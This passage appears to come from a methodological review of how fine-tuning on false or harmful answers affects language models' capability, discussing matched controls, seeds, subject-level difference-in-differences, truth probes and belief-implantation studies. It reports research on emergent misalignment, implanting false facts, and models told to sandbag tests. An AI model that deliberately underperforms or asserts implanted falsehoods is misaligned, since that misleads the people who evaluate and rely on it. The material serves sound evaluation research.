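| Wrong financial answers | −4.1 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Wrong medical answers | −4.4 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
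| Wrong science answers | −1.9 | −3.7 | −3.6 |
| Wrong car-maintenance answers | −0.2 | −3.6 | +1.8 |
| Wrong mathematics answers | −0.3 | −22.6 | +0.7 |

After medical training, the ARC score falls by 4.4 points, but the average of the three tests falls by only 1.0. The models trained on wrong mathematics are a more extreme case. Domingues and colleagues exclude any test whose subject appears in the training data, because they want to measure side effects and not the trained behaviour itself. They therefore leave out GSM8K for these models, and the average of the other two tests rises by 0.2 points. The exclusion suits their purpose, but that average would badly mislead a researcher who wants to know what happened to a model's mathematics.

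GPT-4o wrote the legal, financial, science and car-maintenance answers for Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues. These datasets can serve as controls for one another because they cover different subjects but have the same kind of errors and about the same number of examples. Wrong legal answers lowered ARC accuracy by 10.6 points and wrong car-maintenance answers by only 0.2, so falsity in general can't explain the larger loss. Overwritten facts are not a good explanation either, because bad legal advice would rarely contradict school science, and even the wrong science answers lowered ARC accuracy less than the legal ones did.

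Something about the legal data must have made the models answer science questions wrongly, or at least in a form the scorer rejected. IFEval scores barely changed, which is evidence against a general breakdown in following instructions. The average could also hide a collapse in one or two of the eight models. Domingues and colleagues report only an overall average for their controls' capability, so it is unclear whether correct legal answers would also have lowered ARC.

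Capability tests can also miss damage to ordinary writing. Qwen3-8B gained a point on the three tests, yet the share of its responses that judges rated as coherent fell by 26.5 points, the largest drop of any model. Gupta and colleagues were right to ask for a measure of coherence alongside MMLU. Their benign controls suggest similar damage. The model trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences gave only 918 coherent responses out of 1,200, and the model trained on scatological material gave 1,039 out of 1,200. They give no coherence figure for the starting model, so the training may not have caused all of the incoherent responses.

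#### Whether lost capability explains the misalignment

Domingues and colleagues also use their controls to argue that lost capability did not produce the misalignment they measured. They asked judges to rate eight kinds of behaviour. Four of them (hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination) involve comparing an answer with a reference, so a model that has merely forgotten the facts could appear misaligned. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, these four worsened by 0.261 on average in the harmful models and improved by 0.023 in the controls.

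This is good evidence that the content of the answers mattered. It is weaker evidence about capability, because the controls lost none on average and so can't show how a six-point loss would affect the behaviour scores. The correlations across models and datasets are more relevant, and they show only a weak tendency for models that lost more capability to score as more misaligned (−0.04 to −0.27). For example, Gemma-3-4B lost 5.85 points of capability and Gemma-3-12B gained 1.3, but their overall misalignment scores were nearly identical, at 0.217 and 0.220.

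The results for Ministral-3-14B remain ambiguous. It lost the most capability and had by far the highest misalignment score, 0.565. However, its control model, trained on secure code, scored 0.275 for misalignment, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Ministral may be unusually sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind, although the mismatched prompts in the code datasets may also have contributed.

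Each combination of model and dataset had a single training run, so the paper's error bars cover only the choice of test questions, not the variation between runs. The paper states in one place that each control shares the seed of its harmful counterpart and in another that the seeds differ. A shared seed would remove only some of the noise from the comparison, because the runs diverge as soon as the models are trained on different answers.

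### How much two seeds can change

Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models on both secure and insecure code, using two seeds for all but one, and rated their alignment from 0 to 10. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly less aligned after insecure code than after secure code with both seeds. Three others were significantly less aligned with only one of the two seeds. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the secure-code model scored 0.33 points higher than the insecure-code model with one seed and 0.37 points lower with the other.

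Even where the effect was clear, its size varied with the seed. The gap between the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other. The tests measured alignment and truthfulness, not knowledge, so these figures do not carry over directly to MMLU. But they show that comparing a single pair of models can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether harmful content had any effect.

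### Equal steps or equal learning

A matched control normally gets the same number of training steps as the harmful model, but those steps may not change the two models equally. A competent starting model already assigns fairly high probability to correct medical answers, so its loss on them is small and training adjusts the weights only a little. It assigns much lower probability to wrong answers, so training has to change the weights more before the model produces them.

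If incidental damage grows with the size of the change to the model, a control trained for the same number of steps will show too little of it. The evaluator will then subtract too little for the effect of fine-tuning itself and attribute the rest of the damage to false content. The average gain of 0.14 points in the EMERGE controls may mean that training on correct answers is harmless, but it could also plausibly mean only that this training changed the models very little.

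To check whether the control has changed as much as the harmful model, an evaluator can measure how far each has moved from the starting model. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to each possible next piece of text and is zero when those probabilities are identical. Kaczér and colleagues use it as a penalty to keep a model close to its starting point during training. They note that this needs little extra memory with LoRA, because switching off the added matrices restores the starting model. An evaluator could also keep training the control until its divergence from the starting model matches the harmful model's.

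To address the same problem, Gupta and colleagues recommend training a control on benign but strange data, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences. These are harmless, but the starting model assigns them low probability, so learning them should take larger weight changes than learning ordinary good advice. If such a control loses as much accuracy as the harmful model, unfamiliar data are enough to explain the loss. If the comparison also covers misalignment, the same judge has to grade both models. When Gupta and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge, the misalignment rate for the same aesthetic-preference answers rose from 3.72% to 8.02%.

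Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose matching models by how well they have learned their task. They argue that researchers choose the number of steps, the learning rate and the LoRA rank almost arbitrarily, whereas a practitioner would choose whatever performs best on the task. In their experiments, accuracy on the training task rose over five passes through the data for nearly all models and tasks. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then fell, and their two 8B models ended up about as safe as they had started. A researcher who stopped after one pass would therefore have reported a loss of safety that had almost disappeared by the fifth.

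The number of steps was an equally poor guide to learning in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. They saved checkpoints during training and calculated task progress as the share of the total change in code security reached so far. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the task after 8 of its 40 steps, while Qwen3-235B, with one of its seeds, had learned only 75.1% after 12. A comparison of two DeepSeek models at step 40 therefore includes the effects of 32 steps in which the insecure-code model learned little more of its task.

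Those extra steps can account for much of the difference. Training on insecure code lowered TruthfulQA accuracy significantly below that of the secure-code control in 13 combinations of model and seed. In 11 of them, an earlier checkpoint showed no significant difference, although the model had by then learned 99% of the task on average. The researchers picked the latest checkpoint that met this condition, which weakens the evidence, but most of the loss of truthfulness still seems to have come after the models had learned nearly all of the task. In one of the other two combinations, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with one seed, accuracy had already fallen when the model had learned about 6% of the task, so no choice of checkpoint would have separated the loss of accuracy from learning the task.

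Matching by task performance has its own difficulties. A model learning to give wrong medical answers may go from 12% mistakes to 90%, while its control goes from 12% to 4%. Each can reach 90% of its own final change, but the control's total change is only eight points, so its progress is much harder to measure precisely. Equal shares of such different tasks may also require different amounts of change to the weights. A model can also fail to learn the task at all. In EMERGE, Qwen3.8-27B showed no measurable increase in hallucination or sycophancy even when the training data taught those behaviours, at least on the few questions outside the subjects of the training data. Its capability was also unchanged, but that is poor evidence that false data do no harm, since the model seems to have learned almost nothing from them.

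The safest approach is to save checkpoints from the harmful and control runs and plot accuracy against both task progress and distance from the starting model. If the harmful model scores lower than the control at every comparable distance, its false or harmful content probably caused the loss. If the two curves coincide and the harmful model has only moved further from the starting model, the loss is due to the amount of change. In that case, someone who used a control trained for the same number of steps would wrongly attribute the loss to the content.

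## Whether the loss sits in the subjects of the training data

A matched control separates the effect of false content from the effect of fine-tuning itself, but a single overall MMLU score does not show where accuracy fell. MMLU has 57 subjects, and bad medical advice contradicts a model's existing knowledge in only a few of them. If the training replaced true medical facts with false ones, the harmful model should score lower than its control in medicine and about the same in history and algebra. If the gap is the same in every subject, overwritten knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

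### Comparing two groups of subjects

To run this test, an evaluator divides the exam into the subjects that the training data covers ("in") and all the others ("out"). In each group, the evaluator subtracts the harmful model's accuracy from the control's, and then takes the difference between the two gaps:

D = (A_control,in − A_harmful,in) − (A_control,out − A_harmful,out)

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. A positive D means that the false content lowered the model's accuracy more in the covered subjects than elsewhere. The formula omits the starting model's accuracy because it would cancel out.

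Economists use the same calculation to evaluate policies, and they usually assume that the policy did not affect the comparison group. That assumption is doubtful here, because the model may have learned to answer wrongly in every subject. Both gaps could then be ten points, and D would be zero. An evaluator should therefore report the two gaps as well as D.

In the following invented example, 1,200 MMLU questions form the medical group. The current version of the test has 14,042 questions, slightly fewer than in the original paper.

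| Group | Items | Starting model | Matched control | Harmful model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1,200 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 64.0% |
| All others | 12,842 | 80.0% | 76.4% | 74.9% |
| Whole test | 14,042 | 80.0% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

The harmful model trails its control by 14.0 points in medicine and by 1.5 points elsewhere, so D is 12.5 points. Of the six points lost on the whole test, 3.5 come from fine-tuning itself and the rest from false content. The false content lowers overall accuracy by about 1.2 points through medicine (14.0 × 1,200/14,042) and by about 1.3 to 1.4 points, depending on rounding, through the other subjects (1.5 × 12,842/14,042). The smaller gap outside medicine lowers the overall score slightly more because it applies to about ten times as many questions.

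Whatever lowered the other subjects by 1.5 points probably lowered medicine too, so D, at 12.5 points, is a better estimate than 14 of the loss specific to medicine. Its sampling error comes almost entirely from the medical items, which are the smaller group. Suppose the harmful model alone misses 20% of the medical items and the control alone misses 6%, compared with 5% and 3.5% in the other subjects. The standard error of D is then about 1.4 points, and adding history questions would barely reduce it. Unlike the plain gap, D is unaffected if an unlucky training seed lowers one model's accuracy equally in all subjects.

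The losses in the example are easy to compare because both groups start at 80%. Real subjects start at different levels, and accuracy in a subject near the 25% expected from guessing can't fall much further. Suppose the false training removes a tenth of the accuracy above chance in every subject. Medicine, at 85%, falls by six points, and a hard mathematics subject, at 45%, falls by two. D is then four points, although the damage was not specific to medicine. Domingues and colleagues faced the same problem with their behaviour scores and divided each change by the largest change still possible. With accuracy, an evaluator can divide each gap by the control's accuracy above 25%.

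Subjects may also differ in how easily training on false answers changes a model's responses. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models to memorise wrong answers to questions they had previously got right. The models adopted the wrong answers less often in mathematics and logic than in other fields. A comparison group made up mostly of mathematics questions could therefore make a loss of medical ability look more specific to medicine than it is.

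### Drawing the line between subjects

The evaluator has to group the subjects before seeing any scores. With 57 subjects, about three will show a difference at the usual 5% level by chance, and anyone who groups them afterwards can put the subjects with the worst losses in the "covered" group. The safest option is for someone who has the training data and the exam questions, but no results, to do the grouping.

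The procedure that Domingues and colleagues used for their misalignment prompts would also work for exam questions. They began with a fixed list of 15 domains. GPT-5 proposed a label for each item, a majority vote settled the uncertain cases, and the researchers reviewed every label by hand. They excluded items based only on the domain of the training data, so all models trained on one dataset were tested on the same items. If fewer than 100 items remained for a behaviour, they dropped that behaviour for that dataset.

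Labelling whole subjects is quicker, but published groupings disagree. Wang and colleagues sort the 57 subjects into eight fields. Their health field includes anatomy, clinical knowledge and two medicine subjects, but more than half of its questions come from two psychology subjects. They place nutrition, virology and medical genetics in the life sciences. *Learning from "Silly" Questions Improves Large Language Models, But Only Slightly* (2024) lists clinical knowledge as a social science. An evaluator who used either scheme to study fine-tuning on bad medical advice would put some medical questions in the comparison group.

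That mistake can make the loss appear to spread beyond medicine. In the invented example, suppose that 1,000 of the 12,842 "other" items are really medical and show the same 14-point gap. They account for 1.1 of the 1.5 points by which the harmful model trails outside medicine, and the gap on the remaining 11,842 items is 0.4 points. A simple remedy is to use three groups, for example medicine, neighbouring subjects such as biology and nutrition, and distant subjects such as law and history, and to leave the neighbouring subjects out when calculating D.

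Scores on single subjects are usually too noisy to interpret, because a subject with 100 questions has a standard error of several points. For example, *Learning from "Silly" Questions* compares models trained on eight harmless datasets with a model trained on the seed data from which those datasets were grown. On Global Facts, which has 100 questions, the differences ranged from −5 to +5 points. On High School Psychology, which has more than five times as many questions, accuracy stayed between 85.1% and 86.1%.

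An evaluator can also compare the medical group with a thousand random sets of subjects, each with about as many questions, by calculating D for each set. If one random set in five gives a D as large as the medical group's, the result is weak evidence that medicine differs from other subjects, even if its standard error is small.

### One false fact and its truthful control

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, come close to running this test on a real model. They trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body, and a control on matching documents that correctly put it on the left. The two sets had the same number of tokens and the same number of occurrences of "left" and "right". In a second pair of sets, one gave the capital of Spain as Beijing and the other as Madrid.

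| Training and test | Starting model | Truthful control | False-fact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spleen, all of MMLU | 77.4% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Spleen, Anatomy only | 78.5% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| Capital, all of MMLU | 77.4% | 73.3% | 73.0% |

In both pairs, more than 90% of the fall also occurred after truthful training. The remaining differences of 0.2 and 0.3 points were within sampling error.

The Anatomy scores show why the test needs a matched control. After training on the false spleen documents, the model lost 15.6 points in Anatomy and 7.9 in the other subjects. A difference-in-differences with the starting model as the control would give an extra loss of 7.6 points in the subject the false fact belongs to. But the truthful control answered 84 of the 135 Anatomy questions correctly, and the false-fact model answered 85. Against the truthful control, D is about −1 point, which is no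 evidence of a difference on so few questions.

The same mistake is possible with other subjects. Global Facts fell by 12 points after training on the false capital documents and by only 2 after the false spleen documents. College Medicine fell by 9.2 points after the spleen documents and by 0.6 after the capital documents. These falls are measured from the starting model, so they may come from training on documents about capitals or spleens, whether true or false, rather than from damage near the false fact. Anatomy also fell by 10.4 points after training on a false statement about Spain.

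A model can learn a false fact even when D is near zero. The model trained on false documents preferred the false answer on all 12 of the researchers' direct probes about the spleen's position. MMLU hardly tests that fact. Only six of its questions contain the word "spleen" or "splenic", and two of those ask where the organ is. The model still answered both correctly. One of the six is in Professional Law, which any grouping by subject would place far from medicine.

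The comparison also depended on how the researchers ran the exam. With five worked examples before each question, the starting model scored 72.1%, the truthful capital model 73.2% and the false one 72.1%. The false model now trailed its control, the truthful model, by 1.2 points, more than sampling error would explain, but it scored no lower than the starting model. On Moral Scenarios, the false capital model ranged from 13.3 points behind its control to 8.4 points ahead, depending on the order of the answer options. Truthful training had raised the share of D answers across the test from 24% to 41%, while false training had raised it to 29%. Averaging over several option orders keeps such letter preferences from distorting a subject comparison.

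Repeating the training with other seeds also showed that a single pair of models can mislead. In two of the three capital pairs, the false model and its control differed by about 0.3 points. In the third, the false model beat its control by 10.4 points because the control had dropped to 61.1%. Tian and Rizoiu rightly do not treat this as a benefit of false content, but an evaluator with only that pair could not have known that the control was unusual.

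These models learned one false fact from documents, whereas harmful-advice datasets usually contain thousands of errors, written as answers to users. Falsity had a small effect here, but that may not be true of models trained on such datasets.

### Incorrect advice and an evil character

The incorrect-advice datasets from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* suit a comparison between subjects because each has correct answers to the same questions. The obviously wrong answers are often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contain more technical detail. Fine-tuning on the correct answers did not make GPT-4o misaligned in any field.

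MMLU covers some of the datasets' fields better than others. It has several subjects in health and in law but none in car maintenance, so any effect of false car advice on MMLU must have spread beyond its subject. Comparing the two kinds of error can also help show whether training overwrote medical knowledge. Subtle errors should cause more of the loss if it did, because a wrong technical detail might contradict a particular exam answer, while advice never to see a doctor does not.

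Su and colleagues compared training on the incorrect advice with training on answers from the evil character. For the evil answers, they took questions on health, career development and car maintenance from the same source and had GPT-5 answer them as an assistant with malicious intent. They trained for three passes through the data unless they specify otherwise. MMLU accuracy fell in both the Llama and the Qwen model after training on the incorrect advice and hardly changed after training on the evil answers, but they plot these accuracies in a bar chart and give no figures in the text.

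The subject groups are broad, such as the humanities, and none corresponds to health, careers or cars. The result therefore shows a broad loss, but not whether the loss was greater in the subjects of the advice. Calculating D would require a separate medical group.

They conclude from the evil models that misalignment "cannot be attributed to capability loss or corrupted knowledge". The evidence for this is good but limited. The evil models were misaligned without losing accuracy, so misalignment does not require lost accuracy. The incorrect-advice models lost accuracy but showed almost no misalignment, so a loss of that size was not enough to cause it, at least in these two models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, however, GPT-4o did become misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, under a similar definition of misalignment. Lost accuracy might still contribute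 to misalignment in such a model, and the evil models provide no evidence on whether it does.

The evil models do not explain the loss after incorrect advice either. They provide a partial control, because they show that training on the same kinds of questions need not lower accuracy. But the answers came from different models, GPT-4o for the incorrect advice and GPT-5 for the evil answers, and the evil answers may contain fewer factual errors. In one published example, a user's ankle hurts after cold showers. The evil assistant reasonably suggests poor circulation or a nerve problem, then recommends letting it fester. This advice is malicious, but little in the answer contradicts facts that an exam would test.

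Testing a model trained on correct advice would help show whether the false content causes the loss. Su and colleagues show an example from such a dataset but do not report MMLU results for a model trained on it. If that model also lost accuracy across the subject groups, the cause would be something other than falsity, perhaps the style or length of the advice. The false content would be the likely cause if the model kept its accuracy. Su and colleagues also made a dataset in the voice of a hallucinating character, who blames the sore ankle on an invented disease and prescribes enchanted copper anklets. MMLU scores for a model trained on it would show whether confident falsehoods also lower accuracy when they come from a character.

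### When the loss is broad

A fall in every subject looks like reasoning damage, which by definition does not depend on the subject. A habit of giving wrong answers could produce the same pattern if it spread beyond the subjects of the training data. There is some evidence that gains in truthfulness can spread across subjects. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) trained two 7B models to be more factual in one of three areas (biographies, plot descriptions or medicine). The models also became more factual in the other two areas, though training in the same area worked better. If untruthfulness spreads in the same way, a model trained on false medical answers should lose the most accuracy in medicine and some in other subjects, as in the invented example.

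Training on insecure code can also lower scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions are unrelated to programming. Schreiber and Goldstein found that this loss was partly separate from misalignment, since only 5 of 15 affected cases showed both. They suggest that training may first damage the behaviours closest to the training task. The loss would then shrink as subjects get further from that task, which an evaluator could check by comparing scores in medicine, neighbouring subjects and distant ones.

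However, a habit of giving wrong answers does not always spread. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on false answers in four domains, at several levels of wrongness, and its capabilities held up in all of them. Since broad losses are not inevitable after such training, researchers who find one have to look for a cause in their own models and data.

Format failure can be just as broad. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes three instruction-tuned models that researchers fine-tuned on 9,600 factual question-and-answer pairs. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the starting models' answers to general instructions, and the fine-tuned models became terse. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the share of answers that the scorer could not read rose from 6% to 45%. Knowledge, measured by the probability assigned to the right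 answer, declined far less. Someone who saw only the reasoning scores could easily have concluded that factual training had damaged reasoning. Distinguishing format failure from damaged reasoning requires readable answers and a comparison between recall questions and multi-step questions.

### When the loss is local

A large D is good evidence that the loss depends on the subject, but it does not establish that false facts replaced true ones. Suppose a model trained on wrong mathematics answers becomes much worse at grade-school word problems and no worse at school science. Overwritten facts could hardly explain most of that loss, because each word problem requires a new calculation. The model may have become worse at calculating, or it may have learned to give wrong answers when a question looks like mathematics. Similarly, a model trained on bad medical advice could learn to answer wrongly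 only in medicine, without losing any true facts from its weights.

Learning new facts can also make a model lose old ones in the same area, even when the new facts don't contradict them. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers trained a model on a mix of facts it knew and facts it didn't. Its accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers removed the unknown facts from the training data, accuracy stayed stable.

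The usual matched control is trained on correct medical answers, most of which a competent model has already learned, whereas the harmful model's false answers are new. The harmful model therefore has far more to learn about medicine, and D may measure the loss from learning new material rather than from learning false material. A second control trained on true but obscure medical facts would separate the two effects. If this control loses as much in medicine as the harmful model, falsity is not needed to explain the loss.

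If the fine-tuning overwrote medical knowledge, the loss within the medical group should fall mainly on questions whose answers the training data contradicted, whereas a general habit of answering medical questions wrongly should affect the rest too. To check this, someone who has not seen the scores has to mark which questions the false answers bear on, and the evaluator then compares the harmful model with its control on the marked and unmarked questions separately. A word search will miss some relevant questions, such as one about a blow to the lower left ribs that depends on the position of the spleen without naming it.

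## Whether the model still holds the right answer

When a model gets exam questions wrong after training on data that contradicts the correct answers, it may have lost those answers or may still hold them. Its accuracy could be the same in either case, so an evaluator needs other evidence of which answer the model favours.

### Three readings of one fact

The most direct reading is the model's written answer to an open question, such as which artery mainly supplies the parathyroid glands.

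An evaluator can also list the true answer among several false ones and record the probability the model gives each option's letter. These probabilities show how close the other options came, which letter scoring omits because it keeps only the top letter. Models often favour particular letters, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues rotated the options until each had appeared in every position, then averaged the results.

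The third reading comes from the model's activations, the list of numbers each layer produces as the model processes a statement. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on statements they know to be true or false, so that true statements score high and false ones low. They usually report the probe's AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. It is 1 if every true statement outscores every false one, 0.5 if the probe does no better than chance, and 0 if the order is fully reversed.

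When the written answer is false, the other two readings suggest different explanations:

| Option probabilities | Probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the truth | Scores the truth higher | Learned wrong answering |
| Favour the trained falsehood | Scores the falsehood higher | Overwritten knowledge |
| Favour a falsehood | Scores the truth higher | Hidden knowledge |
| Nearly even | Cannot separate them | A fact lost without a replacement |
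| Favour the truth | Scores the falsehood higher | Unclear |

These readings can disagree even in models that have had no harmful training, so they need a baseline. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to predict the correct option from a model's activations. On TruthfulQA, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers, by 21.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU's science and mathematics questions, the difference was only 0.2 points for both models. A large gap after fine-tuning would therefore be unusual on those MMLU questions, but on TruthfulQA it might have existed before the fine-tuning.

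The test also requires facts that the starting model knew. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a filter that asks the ordinary assistant each question five times and discards the question if its answers do not match the truth.

### Five levels of wrongness

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took all three readings from Qwen3.6-27B after training it on false answers to arithmetic word problems and to questions about trivia, cooking and sports rules. The model wrote the wrong answers itself, then made them more wrong in each of three rewrites. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong every answer was from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. In a published example from a smaller model, the lowest-level answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the highest-level answer has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers trained a separate model on each level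 in each field, plus controls on correct answers.

Training on these answers caused misalignment even though none of them were harmful. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level of wrongness to over 60% at the highest. Misalignment was higher the less the starting model had believed the training answers. Each field's correlations rest on only a few levels of wrongness, but in all four fields they were above 0.8 on one set of questions and above 0.7 on another.

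The three readings differed after training. On new questions from the same field, the models' written answers were about as wrong as the answers in their training data. But when the true answer was listed with one answer from each level of wrongness, the option probabilities still favoured the true answer. The probe's result was less clear. The more wrong the training answers were, the less well the probe separated true answers from answers at that level of wrongness.

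This is the best direct evidence of learned wrong answering, because the models could still pick out the truth. But the written answers and the option probabilities came from different prompts. The training data was ordinary replies to open questions, without option letters, so the models may have learned to answer open questions falsely but not to choose false options from a list. That would still be learned wrong answering, but it would not show that a model ranks the truth higher while writing the falsehood. Comparing the probabilities of "Paris" and "Madrid" as replies to the same open question is one way to check. Some of the false options were also absurd, which made the truth easier to find.

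The models mostly kept their general capability. MMLU accuracy fell to 68.9% in some of the trivia models, slightly below the correct-answer control, and IFEval scores fell somewhat after training on cooking. The MMLU loss did not grow as the training answers became more wrong, even though misalignment did. If false answers themselves had damaged the models' knowledge, the most absurd ones should probably have done the most damage, so the loss is better explained by something else about the trivia training or by ordinary variation between runs. Gemma-4-31B also lost some MMLU accuracy after trivia training, which makes chance a little less likely.

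### One false fact, framed in two ways

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then changed one fact in each model. They started with 20 candidate facts and kept the 12 for which the starting model clearly favoured the true answer. The other eight were all events from after the model's training data ended, so it had not learned a correct answer that training could replace.

They made two datasets of false answers for each fact. For the *instructed* version, they told a model to answer incorrectly on the basis of a false claim, for example that Remain won Britain's 2016 referendum, and never to acknowledge that the claim was false. For the *immersive* version, they described a world where Remain had won and what followed, and told the model that it knew this was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the two framings could affect the trained model only through the answers.

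To measure how much of the true fact survived, they compared the probe's scores for true and false statements about it:

margin = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

A large positive margin means the model still ranks the truth above the falsehood internally. If the margin is zero or negative, the falsehood has replaced the truth, at least as far as the probe can detect.

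All the models asserted the false fact in writing, but most of the immersive models had margins below zero, which suggests that their knowledge was overwritten. The instructed models more often kept a positive margin. They were also more misaligned than the immersive models on all 12 facts with one set of questions, and on 11 with the other. Among the instructed models, the correlation between surviving belief in the truth and misalignment was 0.96 on the first set of questions. This excludes the Pluto fact, for which the model was more misaligned than its margin predicted.

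Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the model becomes misaligned because it asserts something it does not believe. That is plausible, but the correlation could have another explanation. Contradicting a fact that the starting model holds firmly may take larger weight changes, and those changes could cause misalignment while leaving part of the original belief in place. Comparing the models at equal distance from the starting model, as with matched controls, would help separate the two explanations.

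The probe results are also hard to reconcile across the two experiments. Misalignment was highest where the probe was worst at separating trained falsehoods from the truth in the first experiment, which compared levels of wrongness, but where the probe still favoured the truth most strongly in the second, which compared single facts. The researchers explain both results as internal inconsistency, but between different measures. In the first experiment, the option probabilities favour the truth more than the probe does, while in the second, the probe favours the truth and the written answers don't. An evaluator therefore can't treat a high or low probe score alone as a sign of misalignment.

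The capability tests covered two of the facts, Brexit and Germany's legalisation of cannabis. Accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions, scored by answer letter, stayed within about one point of the starting model's, even in the misaligned models. On IFEval, the misaligned models scored five to eight points below controls trained on the true fact. Their training had therefore somewhat reduced their ability to follow instructions, which a letter-scored test would be unlikely to detect.

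### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

A false fact can replace a true one in some contexts but not others. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call this a difference in *belief depth*. They measure whether a model uses the false fact in related tasks, whether it sticks to it when challenged, and whether its activations resemble those for genuine knowledge.

They implanted 24 false facts in Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time, by three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt. The second, AlphaEdit, changes the weights associated with particular facts. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that present the false fact as true. These are mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

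Only training on documents implanted facts that lasted. A model trained on documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F could use the higher temperature when writing code for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the false facts in a prompt also used them in such tasks, but often abandoned them when another model argued against them. The document-trained models mostly kept them, even after a warning that they had just been fine-tuned on something false. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout.

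The documents worked well for plausible claims, such as obscure technical claims and invented recent events, and much less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. One model learned a false inverse cube law of gravity and used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the same law, it identified the law as false. A physics exam would have suggested that training had overwritten the true law, but the critique showed that the true law was still available to the model.

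Training on false data does not necessarily teach a model a coherent false account. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes training models on documents full of errors about biological threats to suppress dangerous knowledge. The training suppressed little of it, and often increased the knowledge of models whose original training data had excluded the subject. The paper suggests that the documents may have contained scattered errors rather than a consistent false account. Harmful-advice datasets may have the same weakness, because thousands of unrelated mistakes do little to train a model toward one false answer to any particular question.

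In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied similar tests to models trained on bad medical advice. They put the probe's scores on a scale from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. In Llama-3.3-70B, training on the bad advice raised the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. Training the same model to speak as a historical figure such as Darwin raised the scores of the figure's outdated beliefs by only 0.05. When asked whether it was sure, the model trained on bad advice defended 56% of the false claims attributed to it, while the models trained to speak as historical figures defended 14%.

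Training on bad medical advice can evidently change more than a model's wording. But probe scores for false statements in the neutral and factual control groups hardly changed, so the training had not made falsehoods in general look true. The defence test also measures something besides belief, because the misaligned model defended only 35% of the true statements it had made. It may have become more likely to defend offensive claims in particular.

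### The pattern of the errors

Wrong answers are also evidence of what the model holds. Its choices should spread over the options if it has lost a fact and has to guess, but concentrate on a particular falsehood if training has replaced the fact with that falsehood.

An invented test has 200 four-option questions, each with the true answer, the false answer from the training data, and two other wrong answers. The starting model has learned 160 of the facts and picks among the four options with equal probability on the other 40 questions. The table shows the expected results after different kinds of damage.

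| Model | Correct | Trained falsehood | Other two options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 170 | 10 | 20 | 85% |
| All 160 facts lost | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25% |
| 120 facts overwritten | 50 | 130 | 20 | 25% |
| 150 facts overwritten | 20 | 160 | 20 | 10% |
| Avoids every answer it knows | 10 | 63 | 127 | 5% |

A model that has lost all its knowledge and a model with 120 overwritten facts both score exactly at chance, with 150 errors each, but their errors are very different. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, about 50 would fall on the trained falsehood, with a standard deviation of about 6. The overwritten model chooses the trained falsehood 130 times.

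With 150 overwritten facts, accuracy falls well below chance. A model guessing on all 200 questions would get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1, and would get 39 or fewer right in about 4% of tests. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* recommends this kind of below-chance cutoff for detecting people who fake hearing loss. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) explain in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that real impairment leaves scores near chance, whereas deliberately avoiding the right answer pushes them below it.

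However, a score below chance does not show whether the model is avoiding the right answer or has had it overwritten. A model may also have learned to repeat the trained falsehoods while still ranking the truth higher, and its written answers would look the same as those of a model whose knowledge was overwritten. To tell them apart, the evaluator can examine the probabilities the model assigns to each answer option, or check whether a habit of answering wrongly also lowered accuracy on questions from the same field that the training data never contradicted.

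A score near chance does not rule out such a habit either. Orthey and colleagues note that many people faking an impairment escape detection by answering at random. Similarly, none of the small models told to underperform in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) scored below chance. They either ignored the instruction or favoured certain answer positions.

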